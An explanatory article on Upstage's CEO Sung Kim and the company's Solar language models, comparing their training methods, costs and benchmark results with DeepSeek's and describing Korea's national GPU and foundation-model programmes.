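# Sung Kim of Upstage on competing with US and Chinese AI labs

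## Sung Kim and Upstage before DeepSeek

Sung Kim (Kim Sung-hoon in Korean order, "Hunkim" to many Korean programmers) is co-founder and chief executive of Upstage, a South Korean company that trains the Solar language models and sells document-reading software. He argues publicly that a Korean firm with far fewer chips than OpenAI, Google or the big Chinese laboratories can still compete with them. The argument drew wide attention in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong model at low cost. By then, Upstage had spent about a year and a half building small models and ranking them against large ones.

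Kim came to language models from software engineering. As a student at Daegu University he wrote Kkachine, which was Korea's first automated search engine, according to the Milken Institute's biography *Sung Kim*. In 1995 he co-founded the company behind KkebiMail, an early Korean webmail service. For his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, he used machine learning to predict software bugs. He has been a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology since 2009 and, according to Upstage, on leave since September 2022. From 2017 to 2020 he was the founding head of Clova AI, the AI division of Naver, South Korea's largest internet company. He left to start Upstage in October 2020 with two Naver colleagues: Lee Hwalsuk, who had led work on reading text in images, and Park Eunjeong, who had led the modelling for the translation tool Papago.

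Upstage sells to other companies, and much of its business is document processing. Its Document AI software turns scans and photographs into text and extracts the fields a customer needs. At a press conference in May 2023, Sung Kim named Samsung Life Insurance, Hanwha Life Insurance and POSCO Holdings as users (The Korea Times, 2023). The software suits insurers because every hospital lays out its receipts differently and clerks used to type them in by hand. In Samsung SDS's customer interview *How Upstage Beat the GPU Supply Shortage*, Minsung Kim, who leads Upstage's cloud business, said the company processes over 60% of all documents handled by Korean insurers. Upstage's second product is the language model Solar. ConnectWave, which runs price-comparison sites, trained a version of it on data about 1.4 billion products.

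Upstage's best-known consumer product in 2023 was AskUp, a chatbot inside the messenger KakaoTalk. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had about 1.3 million users by August. Upstage was therefore a customer of OpenAI when it began to measure its own models against OpenAI's.

### Parameters, chips and Korea's starting position

A language model is, roughly, a very large formula for predicting the next piece of text. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called parameters, and engineers state a model's size in billions (B) of them. Training means adjusting the parameters over an enormous body of text to improve the predictions. Inference means running the trained model to answer a request. Both usually run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

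GPUs for training are harder to supply because they have to work together. Minsung Kim told Samsung SDS that in a run on 50 or 100 GPUs, the chips must communicate constantly, and one fault halts everything. Using twice as many chips at half the speed is a poor substitute because more machines means more faults. His example was a job that takes a month on 50 of Nvidia's H100s, the chip most laboratories wanted in 2023, which comes to about 36,000 GPU-hours.

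Memory is the first constraint on running a model. A parameter commonly takes up two bytes, so a 22B model needs about 44 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU, while a 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes and at least two of those GPUs. A company that wants to keep its data on its own machines pays for the additional GPUs directly.

Another way to save computation is to use only part of a model at a time. A mixture of experts divides the model into subnetworks and sends each piece of text through a few of them. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, uses this design and has about 47B parameters in total. The whole model still has to fit in memory, and the routing complicates both training and running it. Mixtral is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run them, or use them as the starting point for their own model. Upstage relied heavily on using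 open weights as a starting point.

Korea had few advanced AI chips. A 2023 survey by the science ministry found 1,961 H100s in the country, according to The Korea Times' *Calls grow for stronger AI infrastructure in Korea amid rise of DeepSeek*. The research firm Omdia estimates that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and that Tencent and ByteDance each ordered about 230,000. These figures compare a national stock in one year with purchases in the next, but Microsoft's purchases were about 250 times the Korean total, a gap too large for any plausible correction to close.

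Money was short too. Ha Jung-woo, a Naver executive, put the price of 20,000 H100s at about 1 trillion won. In April 2024 Upstage closed a funding round of 100 billion won ($72 million), as Bloomberg News' *AI Startup Upstage Secures $72 Million for US, Asian Expansion* (2024) reported. That brought its total funding since founding to about 140 billion won, enough to buy some 2,800 H100s at Ha's price. Upstage instead rented chips from Amazon's cloud and from Samsung SDS, and in December 2023 Upstage (2023) announced an agreement to use GPUs at a public data centre in Gwangju.

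### Tuning other companies' models

Upstage had its first successes without training a large model from scratch. In July 2023 it entered a 30B model in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking kept by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. On 1 August it followed with a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B that it had trained further on instructions and answers. This model averaged 72.3 on the leaderboard's four tests, compared with 71.9 for GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. The work took two months, according to KED Global's *S.Korean LLM by Upstage beats global benchmark ChatGPT* (2023).

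Based on that 0.4-point lead, Upstage claimed that a small model from a local start-up could compete equally with the giant models of global technology companies. The announcement is reproduced in Upstage's *Starview Vol. 9 Achieving World No. 1 in LLM Performance*. However, the model had 70B parameters, and Meta had paid for nearly all of its training. GPT-3.5 was also no longer OpenAI's best model, since GPT-4 had come out in March. Kim's own statement that day was more modest. He promised to strengthen Upstage's position in "private AI", meaning models that a company trains on its internal data and keeps under its own control.

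Kim's case centred on private models for the rest of the year. On 14 August 2023 Upstage launched the 1T Club, a scheme to collect a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of Korean text from publishers and companies in exchange for discounts and a share of revenue. According to Upstage's *Building a Native LLM* (2023), Korean made up about 0.017% of GPT-3's training data, and the company argued that foreign models therefore handled the language badly. Kim called it "crucial" that Korean industries could freely use high-performance private models. He spoke on the same theme at a Seoul forum on 2 November, under the slogan of Korean "LLM independence", according to SDF's summary of the talk, *The World's Best Private LLM, Created with the Right Data* (2023).

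The language argument already had a weakness. KED Global's *S.Korean LLM war intensifies to fend off ChatGPT* (2023) reported that demand for GPT-4 was growing quickly in Korea because its Korean was better than GPT-3.5's English. A larger foreign model had overcome much of its handicap in Korean without any special work on the language that Upstage could match by collecting text.

### SOLAR 10.7B and depth up-scaling

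In December 2023 Upstage released SOLAR 10.7B, a model with a better claim to be its own. Upstage built it using depth up-scaling, a technique that makes a larger model out of a smaller one that somebody has already trained. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) describe the technique in detail in *SOLAR 10.7B*. (The first author is Dahyun Kim, an Upstage researcher; Sung Kim is listed last, as Sunghun Kim.)

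A model of this type is a stack of layers, each of which processes the text and passes its result upward. Upstage took the 32-layer design of Meta's Llama 2 and filled it with the parameters of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The steps were then:

1. Copy the 32-layer model, so that there are two identical stacks.
2. Remove the last 8 layers from the first stack and the first 8 from the second, leaving 24 in each.
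3. Put the second stack on top of the first, which gives 48 layers and 10.7B parameters.
4. Continue training the joined model on ordinary text, because joining the stacks makes it worse than the original.

Two copies of an *n*-layer model, each with *m* layers removed, have *s* = 2(*n* − *m*) layers in total, which here is 2(32 − 8) = 48.

The removal in step 2 reduces the mismatch where the two copies join. Each layer was trained on input from the layer just below it. If Upstage had stacked two whole copies, layer 32 would have fed into layer 1, a jump of 31 places. With 8 layers removed from each side, layer 24 feeds into layer 9, a jump of 15. Upstage attributed the model's fast recovery during further training to this smaller mismatch, but offered the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test other cuts. It chose to remove 8 layers because it wanted a model between 7B and 13B that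 its hardware could handle, and trying alternatives would have cost too much.

Upstage avoided most of the first training run by starting from a 7B model that Mistral had already trained, so it only had to continue the training. It also didn't need the special software that a mixture of experts requires, because the result is an ordinary model with more layers. The paper doesn't include the number of GPUs or the amount of text used in the continued training, so we can't calculate from it how many GPU-hours this saved.

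The idea was simple enough for others to find or reuse. The paper acknowledges that a community model, Mistral-11B, was built using the same cut-and-join step at about the same time. *XMainframe* (2024) later applied the full recipe to a 30-layer coding model from DeepSeek, cutting 6 layers from each copy to get 48 layers and 10.5B parameters.

Upstage then tuned SOLAR in two stages, first to follow instructions and then to prefer better answers over worse ones. Most of the data was public, and some of it, such as the Alpaca-GPT4 set, consisted of answers written by GPT-4. The final model, SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct, is an unweighted average of two tuned versions' parameters. One version was stronger in arithmetic and the other in most of the other tests. The final model topped the leaderboard, which by then averaged six tests, so the August and December scores are not directly comparable. Three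 of the six appear below next to the average: MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods) and GSM8K (school arithmetic).

| Model | Parameters | Tuned? | Average of six | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct | 10.7B | Yes | 74.20 | 66.21 | 71.43 | 64.75 |
| Qwen 72B (Alibaba) | 72B | No | 73.60 | 77.37 | 60.19 | 70.43 |
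| Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct | 47B | Yes | 72.62 | 71.16 | 64.58 | 60.73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | No | 67.87 | 69.83 | 44.92 | 54.06 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 10.7B | No | 66.04 | 65.48 | 45.04 | 55.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | No | 60.97 | 64.16 | 42.15 | 37.83 |

SOLAR's headline result, beating the almost seven times larger Qwen 72B, compares a tuned model with an untuned one. Before tuning, SOLAR trailed Qwen by more than seven points. Tuning added about eight points, more than half of them from TruthfulQA. On MMLU, the test closest to general knowledge, tuning changed almost nothing and Qwen stayed eleven points ahead. The comparison with Mixtral is fairer because both models were tuned, but SOLAR won narrowly and still trailed on MMLU.

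The gap between the two bottom rows, about five points over Mistral 7B, is the gain from depth up-scaling itself. That is a real improvement at modest size, and it put SOLAR level with Alibaba's 14B model. But the paper has no comparison with a Mistral 7B that received the same extra training without the extra layers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added depth. Upstage did check whether test questions had leaked into the training data. All four of the tests it could check scored below the warning threshold of 0.9, with GSM8K the highest at 0.70.

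Kim's statement at the release went further than the paper's results table. He said Upstage was happy to unveil "a model that surpasses the world's AI companies", according to Lee's article *Korean LLM Solar tops ranking of best open source models*, which listed OpenAI among the competitors beaten. The table includes only open-weight models, none from OpenAI or Google.

### Small models as a business, 2024

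During 2024 Kim's public claims grew more ambitious while Upstage deliberately kept its model small. Upstage renamed SOLAR 10.7B as Solar Mini and put it on Amazon's cloud on 21 March, and Kim said that he and his colleagues had designed the company "from day one" to be a global AI player. Amazon's *Upstage Launches Small Language Model on AWS* (2024) gave the commercial reasons for using a model under 20B parameters, which is cheaper to run and which customers can adapt to their own data. The same month, a newspaper that interviewed Choi Hong-jun, a vice president at Upstage, reported that the company aimed to surpass OpenAI. Kim came close to that claim himself in April, when he said in a press release carried by LegalTech Talk that the new funding would help build "the world's best generative AI model".

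Upstage previewed its next model, the 22B-parameter Solar Pro, on 11 September 2024. Kim called it "the most intelligent LLM that runs on a single GPU" and said it raised the bar for small models. This claim was narrower than the one from April, and better because it specified the hardware limit. Upstage (2024) reported scores above those of similar-sized models from Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Google, and comparable with Llama 3.1 70B, which needs several GPUs. The preview handled only English and was limited to 4,096 tokens at a time, a few pages of text.

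Solar Pro also began as another lab's model. According to the model card, *Solar Pro Preview*, Upstage enlarged Microsoft's 14B model Phi-3-medium with an improved version of depth up-scaling. The press release lists Phi-3-medium among the competitors that Solar Pro had outperformed.

When the finished version of Solar Pro went on sale in December, Kim pitched it to hospitals, banks and law firms, where the work is repetitive and the documents are long. Those customers may not need the best model in the world, and Solar Pro was some way behind the best. The Asia Business Daily reported that it scored 81.4 on MMLU, while OpenAI's o1, also from late 2024, scored 91.8, so Solar Pro got more than twice as many questions wrong.

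## Early 2025: the lesson drawn from DeepSeek

In December 2024, the month the finished Solar Pro went on sale, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model. It scored 88.5 on MMLU, seven points above Solar Pro and about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. DeepSeek said the training run cost less than $6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering and did about as well as OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. In the first week of February, Korean politicians, officials and AI companies met on three consecutive days to discuss how Korea should respond.

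### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37B of its 671B parameters for each token, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Using all 671B would take roughly 18 times as much arithmetic.

This design trains efficiently only if the work spreads evenly over the experts. Otherwise some GPUs are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a training penalty for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a number to each expert's routing score. After every training step it lowered the number for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The number affects which experts receive a token, but not how much their output counts.

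DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which in theory doubles the speed. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, DeepSeek rescaled values in small groups and regularly moved running totals into a more precise format. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

The chips were H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China because of US export restrictions. V3's experts were spread across different machines, so the GPUs would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that does both at once, and limited the exchange by sending each token to at most four machines. DeepSeek also compressed the record that V3 keeps of earlier text, which saves memory when the finished model runs.

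### What the published cost covers

The technical report divides the 2.788 million GPU-hours into 2,664,000 for the main training, 119,000 for teaching V3 to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, so the work would take the whole cluster about 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. For the 8-bit trials alone, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about 1 trillion tokens each. V3 was also trained on output from an internal reasoning model in the R1 series. The cost table has no line for training that model and does not include salaries.

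Upstage could have paid to rent chips for one training run like V3's, but hardly for a cluster of its own and the experiments that preceded the run. At rental prices, the V3 run cost about 8 billion won, or 6% of the 140 billion won that Upstage had raised by April 2024. Buying 2,048 H100s at 50 million won each, a price current in Korea at the time, would have cost about 102 billion won, not including the network to connect them.

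### R1 and small models

DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. For each question the model writes 16 answers. In mathematics and coding, a program can check them against a known result or a set of tests. Each answer *i* then gets a score relative to its group:

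*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive scores more likely. Comparing answers within the group saves memory and computation because it replaces a second large model that other methods use to estimate how well an answer is going.

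R1-Zero, a first version trained only with reinforcement learning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added written examples, general tasks and a second round of reinforcement learning to produce R1.

| Test | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
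| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.5 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics, trailed it by four points in science and was far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use the model from China. Participants in the Korean debate of February 2025 did not yet have DeepSeek's figure for the additional training, which the revised paper of January 2026 puts at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, after preparatory experiments on a 30B model.

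R1 was too large to compete directly with Solar Pro as a model for a single GPU. Even at one byte per parameter, its 671B parameters need at least nine 80-gigabyte GPUs. However, DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason like R1, and released them. The 14B and 32B versions fit on one such GPU. Upstage now faced free competitors in its own size class, and DeepSeek had shown that a small open model could be trained to reason at low cost.

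Korean was a weak point for DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns that the model may reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. Many Korean ministries and banks also blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in early February, mainly over data collection and storage in China. The blocks helped Upstage's case for private models, though a bank could avoid sending data to China by running DeepSeek's open weights on its own machines.

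### Efficiency and its hidden costs

Investors quickly concluded that efficiency could replace chips. When the Seoul stock market reopened after the Lunar New Year on 31 January, the memory-chip maker SK hynix fell 9.9%, while the internet companies Naver and Kakao rose 6.1% and 7.3%. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why DeepSeek AI is a breakthrough for some, a threat for others* (2025) quoted Choi Seung-ho, an analyst at Sangsangin Investment & Securities, who thought strong models might not need overwhelming computing resources. He said Korean developers could narrow the gap with the largest technology companies if DeepSeek's techniques held up. But Lee Jong-wook of Samsung Securities called the optimisation techniques "not particularly groundbreaking" and said the push to optimise showed that memory was still a bottleneck.

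Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver's Future AI Center, disputed the 8 billion won reported as the cost of V3. At a National Assembly meeting on 4 February, he said the figure left out the trial and error of development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought*. The next day he said it also excluded labour, which he put at about 2 billion won per researcher. At that rate, the 18 core contributors named in the R1 paper would cost 36 billion won, more than four times the reported cost of V3. Ha's rate may not match salaries in China, but adding labour at even a quarter of that rate would more than double the published cost.

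Ha still thought DeepSeek had achieved something important. He told the second meeting that it had shown a country could build strong reasoning models without spending on the American scale, according to VentureSquare's *SME Ministry Discusses Latest AI Trends with Start-ups*. He worried that Korean developers could try only methods others had already validated, because one failed run could lose several billion won. Upstage had worked under the same constraint when it built SOLAR 10.7B without testing alternative cuts.

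DeepSeek evidently still needed capital despite its efficient methods, which supports Ha's view. In June 2026 it took its first large outside investment, about 11 trillion won, to expand research and infrastructure, as Han reported in *DeepSeek Secures 11 Trillion Won in First Outside Investment* (2026). That is more than 1,300 times the published cost of the V3 training run.

Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG AI Research, said that Korea had already trained a model cheaply and that few people had noticed. At a science ministry meeting on 6 February, he disclosed that Exaone 3.5 32B, released as an open model in December 2024, had cost 7 billion won ($4.83 million), slightly less than DeepSeek's V3. He thought the model would have won more recognition with better promotion.

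Exaone 3.5 has 32B parameters and V3 has 671B, so similar costs show similar efficiency only if the two models perform about equally well, and Bae's cost figures don't measure performance. The reports also differ on how LG saved money. The Korea Times quoted Bae as saying that Exaone 3.5 used a mixture of experts. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Experts call on Korea to form 'DeepSeek-pursuing' task force* (2025), he said that LG's office assistant, ChatExaone, worked in a similar way by combining several Exaone models.

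Bae's other figures fit Ha's argument better than Bae's own. He said that LG spent less than 10 billion won developing a single language model, but that the "entire development cost" could reach 40 billion. If the larger figure includes research and failed attempts, the final run accounts for only about a quarter of the total.

### What Upstage asked for

Lee Hwalsuk, Upstage's co-founder and chief technology officer, gave the company's most specific response on 5 February at the Ministry of SMEs and Startups' meeting in Seoul. He said that Korean technology did not trail DeepSeek's, but that companies lacked the conditions to concentrate on AI development. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Possible Korean DeepSeek with GPU Secured through Public-Private Investment*, he said they could build comparable models with 15,000 GPUs and two years of undivided work. He considered strategic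 government investment essential.

Running 15,000 GPUs continuously for two years gives about 263 million GPU-hours:

15,000 × 2 × 8,760 = 262.8 million

That is about 94 times the computing used for the V3 run, and it would cost about $526 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. No laboratory keeps every chip busy all the time, but even at one-third use the total equals 31 runs of V3's size. Lee was therefore asking for enough computing for a research programme, with room for experiments and failures, rather than for a single run. His request is consistent with Ha's account of what the $5.576 million leaves out. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that DeepSeek had made large clusters unnecessary, since Lee wanted seven times as many GPUs as DeepSeek had used for V3.

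Bae's estimate was much lower. He said reaching the level of OpenAI's o3, which he ranked above R1, would take around 2,000 Nvidia H200s and about 100 billion won. He wanted the government to give at least that much to companies that could make immediate progress, instead of dividing trillions of won among many recipients.

Lee's claim about skill was hard to test in February 2025. Upstage had shown that it could enlarge and tune models trained by Mistral AI and Microsoft. DeepSeek had trained a 671B model from scratch, written its own training software and programmed parts of the data exchange in low-level chip instructions. Upstage had published nothing comparable, and could hardly have done so without a large cluster.

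Sung Kim spoke about data at the science ministry's meeting on 6 February. The ministry was considering copyright exemptions for the companies it selected for support. Kim said these companies should be free to use domestic data for up to three years and could settle copyright fees and other costs "at a later stage". His proposal would have made it easier for Upstage to get data, which it had been seeking by contract since 2023 through its 1T Club. The club's target was a trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3. Kim seems to have made no public statement about DeepSeek's models or their cost from January to April 2025.

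### The government's GPU plan

The government was already moving towards the number Lee named. On 4 February the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said it should secure about 15,000 GPUs in 2025 and 30,000 by the end of 2026, or early 2027 at the latest. The previous deadline for 30,000 had been 2030. The 2025 target alone was more than seven times the number of H100s that the 2023 survey had found in Korea.

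The schedule depended on a supplementary budget that the National Assembly had not yet passed. The GPU purchases were probably based on a 321.7 billion won project from that year's budget review. At 50 million won per chip, this would buy about 6,400 H100s and leave nothing for connecting them. Ha estimated that a fast network could double the price of 20,000 H100s to 2 trillion won. He suggested that companies buy 5,000 GPUs and the government another 5,000 to 10,000, on the condition that other Korean firms could use the resulting models.

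On 20 February the science ministry took its wider plan to the National AI Committee. The committee's *Plan to Strengthen National AI Capability by Expanding AI Computing Infrastructure* (2025) presented DeepSeek's rise as an opportunity for Korea. It described the country's computing resources as far too small to develop high-performance models and put Korean AI models more than a year behind those of the United States. Its measures were, in order, adding GPUs, developing world-class models and training specialists.

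Even if the government met its target, the 15,000 GPUs would serve the whole country, and Upstage would have to compete for a share with much larger companies such as Naver and LG. In June 2026, Kim still thought state support was far too small and called for at least ten times as much, according to Ahn's *Upstage Chief Says Government Support Must Grow Tenfold* (2026).

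## July 2025 to January 2026: the case for smaller models

In 2025 Kim argued first about model size and later about chips. In May he previewed Solar Pro 2 and said it performed "on par with 70B models, despite its efficient 31B scale", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Unveils Preview of "Solar Pro 2" with Enhanced Korean Language Performance*. The model takes up about 62 gigabytes, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. It can answer directly or, like R1, reason in writing first. Upstage released the finished version in July.

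### Solar Pro 2 among the frontier models

On 21 July Upstage announced that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had listed Solar Pro 2 as a frontier model, the only Korean one. The firm's Intelligence Index combined seven benchmarks covering reasoning, general knowledge, mathematics and coding, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Registered as a Global Frontier Model by Artificial Analysis... First in Korea*. YesPress' *Upstage vs. the giants* gives Solar Pro 2's score as 58. KoreaTechDesk listed scores of 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's V3, and 57.59 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kim said his model was "shoulder to shoulder" with the leading ones.

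These rivals were fairly recent. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, DeepSeek had updated its December 2024 V3 in March, and Kimi K2 was about ten days old. But none of the three reasons at length before answering, while Solar Pro 2's score of 58, five points above V3's, probably comes from its reasoning mode. Artificial Analysis scored several other reasoning models much higher that month, with DeepSeek's updated R1 at 68, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 70, and xAI's Grok 4 at 73.

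Total parameters also exaggerate how much computation Solar Pro 2 saved. If it uses all 31B for each token, as Upstage's earlier Solar models did, it does nearly as much arithmetic as V3, which uses 37B. The main saving is in memory, since Solar Pro 2 runs on one GPU and V3 needs at least nine. *In Japan's digital transformation drive, Upstage LLM sets up David vs Goliath battles* (Kwaak, 2025) reported Upstage's November sales pitch that smaller models could fill gaps left by the giants at a fraction of the cost.

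But Upstage also planned to build a larger model. On 13 August Kwon Sunil, a vice president, described a future 300B-parameter model that would reach over 99% of the performance of the world's best, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Aims for 'AI Technology Leadership' with New 300B-Parameter Solar Model*. By then Upstage had won a place in a government competition that would supply the chips.

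### The national competition

The government announced the Independent AI foundation model project in June 2025 to develop a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign laboratory. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen consortiums applied, ten passed a document review, and in August the government chose five: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI (an offshoot of the game company NCSoft) and Upstage. Upstage led the only consortium made up entirely of start-ups.

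The government planned to evaluate the teams about every six months, cutting them from five to four, then three, then two at the end of 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user testing for 25%. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, most of it shared, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million.

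Upstage also took American money. Amazon's *Upstage and AWS Join Forces to Drive AI Innovation* describes an August agreement under which Amazon would buy a minority stake in Upstage and become its preferred cloud provider for building future models. Upstage was developing a national alternative to foreign AI, but it would depend on a foreign supplier for some of its other work.

### Solar Open

Kim presented Upstage's entry, Solar Open, in Seoul on 30 December 2025, promising "the most authentically Korean AI", as The Asia Business Daily's *[Independent AI Announcement] Upstage* reported. The *Solar Open Technical Report*, dated 5 January 2026, explains how the Upstage Solar Team built the model.

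Solar Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 102.6B parameters, of which it uses 12B for each token. In each layer, the model sends a token to the best-matching eight of 128 experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Upstage limited the model to this size because it had 480 Nvidia B200 GPUs and about three months to train on 20 trillion tokens. The team already expected to enlarge it to about 200B parameters by depth up-scaling, the layer-copying method used to build SOLAR 10.7B.

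The training text came to 19.7 trillion tokens. English made up 13 trillion of these, mathematics and code 3.7 trillion, and general Korean text only 1.1 trillion, or about 6%. Even that was hard to find, since Korean accounts for about 0.8% of indexed web content. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens of the total with Solar Pro 2 and other companies' open models. (In one passage the team describes all 4.5 trillion as Korean, which is hard to square with its own count of Korean text.)

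Upstage trained the model on rough, varied text first and better text later. The share of synthetic material rose from 10% to 64%, and the filters eventually kept only the top 35% of documents by educational quality. The last 1.5 trillion tokens included half a trillion of hand-selected Korean content. After about 11 trillion tokens, the unfinished model caught up with GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 23 trillion tokens, on three general tests in English. It took 17.8 trillion tokens to catch up on the Korean versions. Progress in Korean may have been slower because the best Korean material came late in training.

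The most direct gain for Korean came from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Upstage gave it a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens and trained it on extra Korean. In ordinary Korean answers, each token covers an average of 4.69 bytes of text, compared with 3.19 for DeepSeek V3. Solar Open therefore needs about 32% fewer tokens to write the same answer, and each token takes computation to generate.

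### Training on 480 GPUs

Upstage's engineers started at about 4,000 tokens per second, evidently per GPU, and finished at 7,200, an 80% gain. At first, all 60 machines split one copy of the model between them and spent too long exchanging data. The biggest improvement, 26.5%, came from dividing them into six groups of ten, each with its own copy, which kept most of the traffic inside a group. Another 13.7% came from fixing an oversight in the routing, where one step switched to more precise, slower arithmetic and never switched back.

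Upstage built a system it calls SnapPO for reinforcement learning. The model generates 8 to 16 answers to each question and saves them, a separate program scores them, and training starts only when the scores are ready. Because the three jobs run separately, engineers can change the scoring without generating the answers again, and can add machines to whichever job is slow. The drawback is that the model learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, so Upstage also stores the probability the older version assigned to each answer and uses it in training.

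Upstage said that SnapPO halved training time and that this and the faster throughput together saved about 12 billion won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI" Upstage Sola Open Surpasses China's DeepSeek in Performance*. The technical report has no won figure, but its speeds allow a rough check of the main training run:

- At 4,000 tokens per second, 480 GPUs need about 119 days for 19.7 trillion tokens.
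- At 7,200 they need about 66 days, or 760,000 GPU-hours.
- The difference is about 608,000 GPU-hours.

If the whole saving came from this run, each GPU-hour would have cost nearly 20,000 won, or about $15. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an H800. A B200 is faster and costs more to rent, but probably not seven times more, so much of the 12 billion won must come from the reinforcement learning or from a high assumed price.

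The comparison with DeepSeek's V3 is still favourable to Kim. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token:

- Solar Open: 6 × 12 billion × 19.7 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴
- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Upstage trained Solar Open with about 43% of the computation used for V3 and 23% as many chips, though its chips were newer. According to a second-hand report from August 2025, Upstage used only 10% of the chips that others needed. It is unclear which companies or training run this figure refers to, but it is very unlikely to describe Solar Open, since the government had only just chosen the teams. The published numbers for Solar Open don't support the 10% figure when compared with V3.

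Lee Hwalsuk's February 2025 request for 15,000 GPUs over two years looks large beside Solar Open's main training run, which used roughly 0.3% of those GPU-hours. Like DeepSeek's published cost, that figure leaves out failed experiments and later tuning.

### Results by language

Upstage's technical report compares Solar Open with two open-weight models of similar size: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, and GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The OpenAI model has adjustable reasoning effort, and the table below uses its "high" setting.

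| Test | Language | Solar Open | gpt-oss-120b (high) | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMMLU (exam questions) | Korean | 73.0 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| CLIcK (culture and language) | Korean | 78.9 | 77.2 | 48.3 |
| KBL (law) | Korean | 65.5 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| KorMedMCQA (medicine) | Korean | 84.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| Ko-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Korean | 80.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | English | 88.2 | 88.6 | 83.3 |
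| GPQA Diamond (science) | English | 68.1 | 78.0 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | English | 74.2 | 89.9 | 71.9 |
| Tau² Retail (customer-service tasks) | English | 59.3 | 76.5 | 71.9 |

In Korean, Solar Open beat gpt-oss-120b on 8 of 13 tests, with its clearest lead in medicine. In English, it won 2 of 17 and tied one. Upstage had written or translated several of the Korean tests. Despite its strong Korean exam results, Solar Open scored 3.4 on Ko-GDPval, a test of producing Korean business documents, while its successor scored 86.8, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

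When Upstage announced the open release on 6 January, it compared Solar Open with a better-known model, DeepSeek R1. It said Solar Open had achieved 110% of R1's performance in Korean, 103% in English and 106% in Japanese, at 15% of the size. The version was R1-0528, which DeepSeek had released on 28 May 2025 and had since replaced with newer models, most recently V3.2 in December. The technical report has no DeepSeek scores and no Japanese results, so readers can't use it to check the percentages.

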